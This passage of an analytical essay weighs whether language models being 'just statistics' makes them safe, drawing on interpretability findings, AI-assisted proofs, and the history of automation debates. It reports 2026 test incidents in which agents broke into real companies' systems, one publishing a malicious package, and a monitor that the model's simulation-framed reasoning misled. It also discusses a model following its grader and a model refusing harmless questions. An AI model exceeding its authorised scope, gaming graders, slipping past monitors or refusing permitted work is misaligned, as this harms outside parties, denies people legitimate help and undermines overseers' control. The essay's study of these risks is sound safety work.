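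Vafa and colleagues also cite two studies that found a "bag of heuristics" inside models, meaning a large collection of narrow rules of thumb. One found rules in an Othello network that apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a certain square has just been played and its neighbour is occupied. In the other, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic using many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. These units produce the right answer only in combination.

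Heuristics may work better than the word suggests. Claude also combines rough rules to add 36 and 59, and it gets the right answer. If there are enough narrow rules, they are hard to distinguish from a general procedure until someone finds a case they do not cover. Such cases can be hard to find because the model is accurate on the ones people have already checked. For example, the orbit model scored almost perfectly even though it had not learned a usable concept of gravity.

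What a network learns also depends on how people build and train it. Vafa and colleagues mention a different type of network that did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up study of transformers, argues that inductive biases guide the kind of world model a transformer learns. The description "learned by prediction" therefore fits both the network that adds on a circle and the one with five laws of gravity.

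Premise 2 of the argument from statistics to safety is that statistical systems lack some property X. This is false if X means having any general procedures or any internal model of what the text describes. If X means having a single coherent model of the world that works everywhere, the premise may be true of many language models, but a system probably doesn't need such a model to do serious harm.

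### Results that nobody had published

The experiments so far examine models' internal workings. Another approach is to test whether a model can produce something correct and important that wasn't in its training text because nobody had discovered it yet. Two results from 2026 are especially hard to attribute to copying.

A digital signature lets your browser check that a website is what it claims to be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has been looking for new signature schemes that even a quantum computer couldn't break. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model then found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Nobody was using HAWK, and larger keys are still impractical to break.

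Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together as agents that could run mathematical software and consult published research. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The human in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. The attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so running it shows whether it works.

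Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, calls the two results "very different in quality", so they should be judged separately. At first Claude would not seriously attempt the AES problem and answered that no improvement was possible. A researcher had to tell it that models give up on such problems too easily, and later had to stop it from switching to an easier cipher. We would expect a model that predicts human text to start out pessimistic, because experts have written for decades about how hard AES is to attack. Claude nevertheless found an improvement after predicting that there was none.

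The other result was in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about a function whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros lie on one line. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not a subtly different statement, and several separate proof checkers accepted it.

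Aaronson (2026) meant his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, as a joke. He then added a note because people on social media were scolding him for belittling the models.

The proof builds on existing mathematics, as nearly all new mathematics does. Alpöge describes its argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, which dealt with a related but easier problem. A sceptic could call this "recombining patterns in the training data", but if that includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, it isn't much of a limitation.

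### How much of this is prediction?

Neither result shows what next-token prediction can do on its own. Claude models also go through reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer even if no person would have been likely to write it. This matters a lot for open problems, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. In almost everything they wrote about it before November 2026, people said that nobody could prove it, so a base model that faithfully predicted such text would have produced the same claim. Researchers could separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning by giving a base model the same tools and budget, but Anthropic's account of the HAWK work doesn't include such a trial.

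Tools also contribute a good deal. Suppose a model wrote 17 million lines of proof without checking them, and each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error. The chance that the whole proof was correct would be about e⁻¹⁷, or one in 24 million. With Lean, the checker rejects a mistaken step and the system can try again, so the mistake doesn't spoil the rest. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested this kind of checking and backtracking as an answer to the worry about accumulating errors. The proof is therefore an achievement of the model and the checker together.

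People disagree more about how much the human partner contributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement that he had the idea of combining two approaches from a simplified setting and guided the work towards the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but stresses that it took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. He doubts that current AI could have done it alone.

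Marcus is right that nobody simply typed in "solve Riemann", which is a good reason not to treat the proof as evidence that Claude can do research of this kind unaided. But it is weaker evidence about what AI in general can do without an expert. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In the HAWK project, the human partner supplied little technical direction. Someone who wanted to misuse such a system might therefore not need to be an expert in the field.

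## Whether serious harm requires understanding or intention

A sceptic can accept that language models do original mathematics and still think they are harmless. Walid Saba thinks so because they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and so can't decide to hurt anyone. This is premise 3 of the argument from statistics to safety, that nothing without X can pose a serious risk, with intention as X. Two pioneers of computing argued about a very similar question in 1960.

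### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the mathematical study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine produces only what people put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. IBM had checkers programs that learned which features of a position were associated with winning and which with losing. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

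Wiener thought such machines could be dangerous partly because they are fast. An off switch can't prevent a disaster unless the operator finds out in time that the machine needs switching off. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can't stand up because his muscles work but send back no information about where his body is. In one example, a factory owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. By the time he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier, he has an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and he goes bankrupt. In another, a machine has to learn to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

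Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, and "it does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer specified. By 1964 his own program was consistently beating him. Burck's (1964) Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's explanation that the program used no technique unknown to people but had a perfect memory and could do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

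Samuel may have been right that machines have no will, but most of Wiener's examples don't require one. The bottle factory has no will, and everything it does follows from the owner's instruction. Samuel's account describes it accurately, yet it still bankrupts the owner. His reply works better against another part of Wiener's article, which compares machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters. A slave has purposes that conflict with the master's, and Wiener doesn't explain where a machine would get such purposes.

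Samuel's other claim, that a machine can do nothing until somebody has shown it how, is harder to defend today. Nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows, and the researchers who trained GPT-4o on insecure code didn't specify its remarks about enslaving humanity. Samuel accepted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Developers have since built machines that learn most of what they do without instruction, and they didn't need to copy the brain.

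Two decades after the exchange, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged his fears largely unjustified. That was a fair verdict on the computers of the time. Samuel was commenting on a more cheerful paper of Wiener's from 1952, which said that the dangers of machines come from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from any independent will. Wiener was much more worried by 1960, but his explanation of why the bottle factory ruined its owner still didn't depend on an independent will.

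### Two machines with the same outputs

Ned Block imagined a machine with a stored reply to everything, which could behave exactly like something that understands without understanding anything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he used it to argue that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, and that looking up stored replies is not enough. He didn't require the processing to be like ours, and thought it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their minds worked differently.

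Suppose one power company connects Block's machine to its control software, and another connects a system that understands electricity perfectly and hates the city it serves. Suppose also that the two systems give the same output for every input. One night both receive the same readings and send the command that opens the circuit breakers. The hospitals in both cities lose power, even if Block is right about which system is intelligent.

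The obvious objection is that nobody observes a system's response to every input. A complete table for 20-token sequences would not fit in the universe, as calculated earlier, so people know only that two systems have behaved alike in the cases they have checked. How each system behaves in a new case depends on its mechanism. If the engineers install an unfamiliar type of alarm, a saboteur who understands alarms can work out how to disable it, but a table with no entry for it is useless. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly and then produced nonsensical laws of gravity is a real example of this kind of failure.

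This objection gives sceptics a good argument, because a system with no general grasp of its surroundings should be bad at carrying out a hostile plan against people who keep changing the defences. But the same weakness may make accidents more likely. For example, a system that can't cope with an unfamiliar fault log may cut off the power by mistake. It isn't obvious whether the lower risk from hostile plans outweighs the higher risk of accidents.

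The thought experiment shows only that once a system has produced a harmful command and the equipment has carried it out, the damage doesn't depend on whether the system understood the command. Whether a system without understanding would ever produce such a command depends on the particular system.

### Competence, goals and intention

"It doesn't really want anything" can mean several things, some more important for safety than others. Lin distinguishes task competence, the ability to do a job reliably, from agency. A pocket calculator has task competence in arithmetic, but nobody thinks it is trying to achieve anything.

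Some systems between a calculator and a person have what we can call functional goals, meaning that they steer towards an outcome and tend to find another route when something blocks one. We can test for this by interfering. If a plane turns and a heat-seeking missile turns after it, the missile has the functional goal of reaching the plane. If an agent's search fails and it tries different search terms, it has the functional goal of finding the article. Lin notes that a language model in a loop with tools can work as a decision-making controller. The functional goal then belongs to the whole system and may exist only while the loop is running.

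Intention in the full sense requires more than this. A person who intends to black out a city has some idea of what a blackout is, wants it to happen or sees a reason for it, and acts because of that. Philosophers disagree about exactly what intention requires, and about whether that includes consciousness. Saba may well be right that language models don't have beliefs, desires and intentions in this full sense.

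Intending harm matters more for blame than for danger. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much more aggressively than he had planned and disabled thousands of machines. Morris hadn't intended the damage, and the worm had no understanding of computers. It needed only some task competence, a very simple functional goal and a network to spread through.

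A sceptic could reply that the worm was dangerous only in the way a hurricane is, and that Saba reserves the word "dangerous" for entities that decide to do harm. Saba is free to define the word that way, but then a power company can't use the claim that "language models are not dangerous" to judge whether installing one is safe.

### Playing a character

*Role play with large language models*, a 2023 *Nature* paper by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, suggests that a chatbot plays a character. Its training text is full of people and fictional machines, the prompt sets up a helpful assistant, and the model produces what such a character would plausibly write next. If the conversation starts to resemble a story about a machine that fears for its life, the character may start to talk like that machine. On this account, a chatbot that pleads with a user not to switch it off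 is playing a part, though a believer in machine minds may hear a real plea and a sceptic may hear meaningless text.

"Role Play with Large Language Models" argues that a model doesn't have to settle on one character, and illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot can give answers that fit its previous ones without ever having chosen an object. If you regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the text so far is usually compatible with many characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

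Shanahan and colleagues warn against taking much comfort from the view that a language model only plays characters and has no hidden self with plans of its own. A character who is afraid of dying might lie or threaten people, and if the model can send emails, it may send the threatening email that the character would send. That email can do the same harm whether the fear is real or part of a role. When an actor plays a poisoner, the other actors are safe because someone backstage has filled the bottle with coloured water. People affected by a language model have no such protection unless those who deploy it make sure that its tools are harmless.

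The role-play view fits the insecure-code experiments well, since training a model to act as a saboteur in one area seemed to make it take on the character's other traits. It probably fits heavily trained agents less well, because reinforcement learning rewards results and can reinforce habits that help almost any character achieve them. o3's training versions showed a growing tendency to follow the grader, which looks more like such a habit than like role-play.

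### The 2026 intrusions

In several tests during 2026, language models were supposed to attack imaginary companies but attacked real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, disclosed three such incidents, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and the prompt did not limit where they could look. The usual safeguards against misuse were off, as is normal in such tests.

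One of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, came across a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, assumed it must be part of the exercise, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically, and looked for it elsewhere. After long deliberation, it decided it was on a replica of the whole internet and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

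In Anthropic's judgement, the most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The repository removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. These machines probably all belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

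Other developers had similar cases. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, but reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's statement that the error was made by Irregular, the outside firm testing its Muse Spark model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a news report that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, which Google confirmed. Irregular had run Anthropic's tests too. Because many of the cases involved one firm's set-up, they are not independent evidence of how often such incidents happen, but they do show that the behaviour isn't limited to one developer's models.

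None of these intrusions was a catastrophe, but they matter for premise 3 because nobody intended them. As Samuel would point out, Anthropic wanted the models to attack something. But it didn't want them to attack these companies, which the models found on their own.

### Checking whether a subgoal is achieved

The Mythos 5 run also directly tests Saba's argument that a language model can't carry out a harmful plan because it can't decide what is true and so can't tell when it has achieved a subgoal.

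To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account with the repository, which required an email address. The email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number and didn't find one, then tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, which also failed. Finally, it went back to looking for an email provider, found a free one that the repository had not blocked, and registered. The whole run took more than 1,800 actions. After each action, the software added the result to the model's input, such as an error message if a form was rejected or a confirmation if registration succeeded. The model didn't need a general ability to decide what is true, because the website's response was enough to show whether the last step had worked.

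Saba calls language models "passive", and a model that only answers questions can't find out whether its plan is working. His argument is much more plausible for that kind of system than for an agent. The internal research model is another example of a system that could tell whether its plan was working, because it detected that its target had disappeared and changed its approach.

He could still point out that Mythos 5 got the most important fact wrong, since it kept writing that the internet it was using was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the run, the model clearly treated a result as a sign of the real internet after only about 1 per cent of its actions.

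Saba is partly right about the weakness but wrong about its effect. A mistaken belief can make an action more dangerous, as when someone fires a gun thinking it is loaded with blanks. Mythos 5 could detect whether each step had worked, and its apparent mistake about the larger situation helped the attack continue.

### Recklessness without concealment

It is hard to say whether Mythos 5 made a mistake. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and it called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it withdrew part of this and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

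The researchers went back to points in the Mythos 5 run, changed the evidence and let the model continue. In one experiment, they added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, and even then the model sometimes looked for a simulated place to upload the package. Measurements of its internal activity gave weak hints that it had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive.

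The company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they could still establish what Mythos 5 had done, which systems it had entered and which changes to the situation made it stop. They could therefore assess the danger without settling whether the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's September assessment found biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness. In criminal law, recklessness usually involves knowingly taking an unjustified risk, which is a state of mind. Anthropic defines it as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, which a system can have whether or not it has a mind.

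In the four incidents, the company found no attempt at concealment, no coordination with other agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. It was judging its own products, but it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to the records for a separate investigation. If the finding holds up, it supports the sceptics' view that these systems weren't plotting against anyone.

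Anthropic tested whether one of its existing monitors, which reads a model's actions and reasoning, would have caught the Mythos 5 attack. The monitor flagged only around 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning described a simulation and the monitor accepted that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. As far as Anthropic could tell, the model wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but its reasoning would still have helped to hide the attack.

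The propensity also varies between models that are equally statistical. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 per cent respectively. These figures are probably higher than ordinary use would produce, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also correctly judged that the test was a simulation, but the comparison between them is still informative.

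Training seems to explain some of the variation. Anthropic had exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that an impossible task could not be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early versions of these exercises and another without, and released the second, partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls this choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both models predict tokens, so no one could have used that fact to determine which was safer.

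### When a person supplies the intention

Misuse raises none of these problems about machine minds, because a person supplies the intention. Saba compares it to the misuse of a knife and is right about who is to blame, but a knife doesn't add much to what its owner knows. A language model can supply skill that the user lacks, as it did for the researcher who didn't specialize in the branch of cryptography behind HAWK. The risk of misuse therefore depends mostly on the model's competence at the task, along with how readily it complies and how well the safeguards work.

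A conversation with a language model can shift a person's opinions, however much or little the model understands about that person. Persuasion is a useful case because people tend to think it takes conviction, or at least an understanding of the listener. A fraudster could presumably use the same ability to raise money for a fake charity, and the donors would lose just as much as if a person had written the appeals.

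### Risks that depend on stable goals

Some of the gravest predictions about AI do depend on more than competence and a task. One is that a model will behave well during testing because it is waiting for a chance to act differently after release. Another is that many copies of a model will work together over months towards something nobody asked for. Both require a goal that persists from one conversation to the next and stays much the same whether or not anyone is watching, so a character that disappears when the prompt changes would not be enough.

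A modest version of premise 3 seems right for these risks, because a system without stable goals would have great difficulty carrying out a secret plan that lasts for months. But the goals would only have to be functional. A tendency in the weights that steers every copy towards the same outcome could be enough, whether or not the model consciously wants anything. The goal could also come from outside the weights. If an operator restarts an agent every morning with the same instructions and yesterday's notes, the whole system can pursue one goal for a year even if the model retains nothing overnight. If those instructions are careless, the system could pursue a badly specified goal, much like Wiener's bottle factory.

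The evidence is mixed on whether today's models have stable goals of their own. In the Mythos 5 experiments, a reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time if it came three turns earlier. That looks more like a tendency to continue what it was already doing than a settled purpose. But o3 showed an increasing tendency to follow its grader across a range of programming tasks, which is roughly how a stable functional goal would first appear.

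The alarm example from the power company falls somewhere in between. To disable the alarms and lock out the engineers, a system needs a functional goal that lasts one night, and the Claude models kept going for 10 to 34 hours. Copies of a model can also fail together without sharing a plan. If a misleading error message leads one copy to treat a real power grid as a simulation, it will probably do the same to many others.

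## What the statistical account predicts correctly

Sceptics make a stronger case when they specify what the training rewarded instead of saying "just statistics". A claim about the training objective can predict where a model will go wrong, and researchers can test that prediction, while "just statistics" fits any behaviour. Several such predictions have held up, at least in part. They are all about mistakes, which can make a system either less or more dangerous.

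### Embers of autoregression

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known predictions. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the ones before it.) The paper borrows an approach from biology, which is to predict an animal's abilities from the problems it has to solve. Clark's nutcracker, which buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have guessed this. In pretraining, a language model has to predict the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.

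One test of GPT-4 used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is often used to hide spoilers on internet forums, while a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer. Anyone who can undo one can undo the other. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

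The researchers then kept the shift at 13 and varied the hidden sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13 per cent of scrambled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When GPT-4 had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97 per cent if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53 per cent if the result was an unlikely one.

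McCoy and colleagues derive this from Bayes' rule, which for a given input says that

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common that answer is in ordinary text. Only one sentence fits the message exactly, so the second factor should matter only when the model has learned the cipher imperfectly and leaves some probability on near misses. Suppose the true sentence scores ten times higher on fit than a near miss, but the near miss is 100 times more common in ordinary text. The near miss is then ten times more probable overall, and the model writes a fluent sentence that is wrong.

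This argument is much better than the slogan because its predictions could have turned out wrong. It is also more modest. McCoy and colleagues say explicitly that they predict which tasks are harder for language models, not which are impossible, so their results don't show that statistical systems lack any particular ability.

### What happened to the embers

GPT-4 is now an old model, and developers have since added much more reinforcement learning. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. It did far better than GPT-4 on rare tasks, scoring 99.9 per cent at forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, against 100 per cent for ordinary first-letter acronyms. In sorting, the researchers found a gap only when they made the task harder by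 using words that all began with "i". o1 then did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. The effect of how likely the answer was showed more clearly, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

More recent models show a similar pattern with riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 genuine riddles and altered versions of them. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays only three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. The models solved 84.9 per cent of the genuine riddles but only 50.7 per cent of the altered ones, whereas a hundred people solved 50.5 and 80.5 per cent respectively.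 If a model could recite a riddle from memory, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version, as we would expect if it was recalling the answer.

None of those models used their extended reasoning mode, which probably made the effect larger. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models with reasoning switched on, using 544 questions that most people find easy. The models still sometimes solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail, but this explained only about 8 per cent of their wrong answers.

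Programming languages give the most dramatic example. Brainfuck is a deliberately awkward language, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has over 300 times as many projects labelled Python as Brainfuck. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short problems. The best models solved all of them in Python. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved 2.5 per cent from the documentation alone, and 6.2 per cent when it could run its program, see the results and try again up to five times. Brainfuck is hard for people too, so rarity can't be the only reason, but a sceptic could reasonably have predicted a large drop.

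A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested GPT-5.4 as an agent on the same problems (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). It could save files and test programs without limit before submitting one. This time it solved 79 of the 80. It mostly wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, although nobody had suggested this. When the researchers prohibited this method, its score fell to 29.

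The agent had turned a rare task into a common one. McCoy and colleagues' account helps explain why this works so well, but someone who used it to predict that GPT-5.4 could not write Brainfuck would have been badly wrong about the agent. Weaker models didn't find the strategy or couldn't use it. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 4 problems in the same set-up, and a written description of the strategy didn't help.

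### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that ordinary training produces such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. In one of its examples, the language model DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and gave a different wrong date each time, although the question asked it to answer only if it knew.

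Their main result compares writing answers with judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half of the items are correct statements and half are plausible errors chosen at random. A model can take the quiz by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If it rarely wrote errors, it would have to give them little probability, and so it would do well. A model that does badly on the quiz must therefore also write errors, and Kalai and colleagues prove roughly how many:

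error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the quiz − (number of correct answers / number of plausible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements really occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small because a model that is too confident or too cautious overall can lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities.

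Suppose a model knows the birthdays of four-fifths of the people it is asked about and has no information on the rest. On the quiz it can only guess for the remaining fifth, and it gets half of those items wrong, or 10 per cent of the total. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, which makes the second term about 0.3 per cent. If δ is close to zero, the model will state a wrong birthday at least 19.7 per cent of the time. We would expect about the same from someone who guesses whenever they don't know a birthday. The theorem matters because it also covers cases where the model has partial knowledge or can't represent the right rule.

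Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has no information on from the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. The idea that this share gives a rough estimate of how much a sample has missed goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" every time, but it would predict text terribly and δ would be large. Later training could teach it to give that answer when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues think the way developers score tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. If a wrong answer lost nine points,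 guessing would raise the expected score only when that chance was above 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating such penalties in the instructions of the main tests that developers compete on.

This part of the argument is about incentives, and students who face the same marking scheme also guess. The mathematical part applies to any system that is fitted to a distribution of text and has to produce an answer, whether or not it predicts the next word or uses a transformer. It therefore supports the description "statistical" better than "next-token predictor".

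What the account predicts also depends on what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines truth only by what the source documents could say. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement a model produces that is absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, whether it is an invented birthday or a correct discovery that nobody has written down yet.

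As the statistical account predicts, language models still often give no warning when they are wrong. In Kelly and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative on only 7 per cent of the questions they failed, compared with 14 per cent for Google's models and 39 per cent for Anthropic's. The researchers didn't check how often the models hedged on questions they got right, so a higher figure may only mean that a model hedges more overall.

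### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument about accumulating errors, described earlier, in talks in 2023. In general form, if each of n tokens has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

The same formula applies to the steps of a task. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time. Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions while publishing its malicious package, and at that error rate its chance of finishing without a fatal error would have been about one in 72 million.

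Mythos 5 did get through, after many failed attempts. LeCun's formula treats every error as permanent. If a system makes an error on one step in 100 but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it completes 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, its success rate still falls to 37 per cent. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how many errors the system can catch, which the formula leaves out.

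If each token carried a fixed risk of ruining the answer, models that wrote more before answering would do worse. Kelly and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did better when it wrote more. At the low setting it wrote an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per question, and at the high setting 6,616. Its score for consistent accuracy rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on questions about images. Reasoning seems to catch errors in a calculation, but a model that has miscounted the mugs in a picture usually goes on reasoning about the wrong number.

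Catching errors is a skill that some models lack. When Sharma and colleagues allowed agents to run more test programs, Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems, while Haiku 4.5 still solved almost none.

LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. We can check this for repeated questions using results from Kelly and colleagues, who arranged their questions in 136 families of four similar ones and asked each question six times. From the answers, they estimated how often a model would get all four questions right on four tries each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answers correctly 97.8 per cent of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every question, it would pass 0.978¹⁶, or 70 per cent, of the families. Its estimated score was 92.4 per cent, because it repeatedly failed the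 same few questions and was almost perfect on the others.

A long task may go better than the formula suggests if it avoids a model's weak spots, and much worse if it includes one, so the average error rate alone isn't enough to predict the result.

### Single tries and consistent accuracy

Even with this clustering, scores fall considerably when models must answer consistently. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries, but averaged 86 per cent on the 16-answer measure. Requiring consistency also widens small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind on consistency, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

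These figures are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also didn't measure how consistent people are. On single tries, human volunteers without a calculator were right 91 per cent of the time, less often than the best models. But people and models tended to struggle with different kinds of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A power company that judged a model by its skill at logic could easily overestimate how well the model reads dials.

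The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. Kelly and colleagues cite evaluations in which the share of tasks that agents complete reliably drops sharply as the tasks get longer, which is the direction LeCun predicted. They also cite a study that found agents' consistency has improved more slowly than their accuracy. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions a general-purpose OpenAI model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in one shot in May 2026. One success doesn't establish a success rate, and we don't know how many similar attempts failed, but it is evidence against the idea that a long chain of reasoning is bound to fail.

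### Whether more computing can buy reliability

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, make a stronger claim, that no feasible amount of computing could make language models reliable enough for science. They start from scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as developers increase its size, its data or the computing used to train it. A simplified version is

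error ∝ N^(−0.1)

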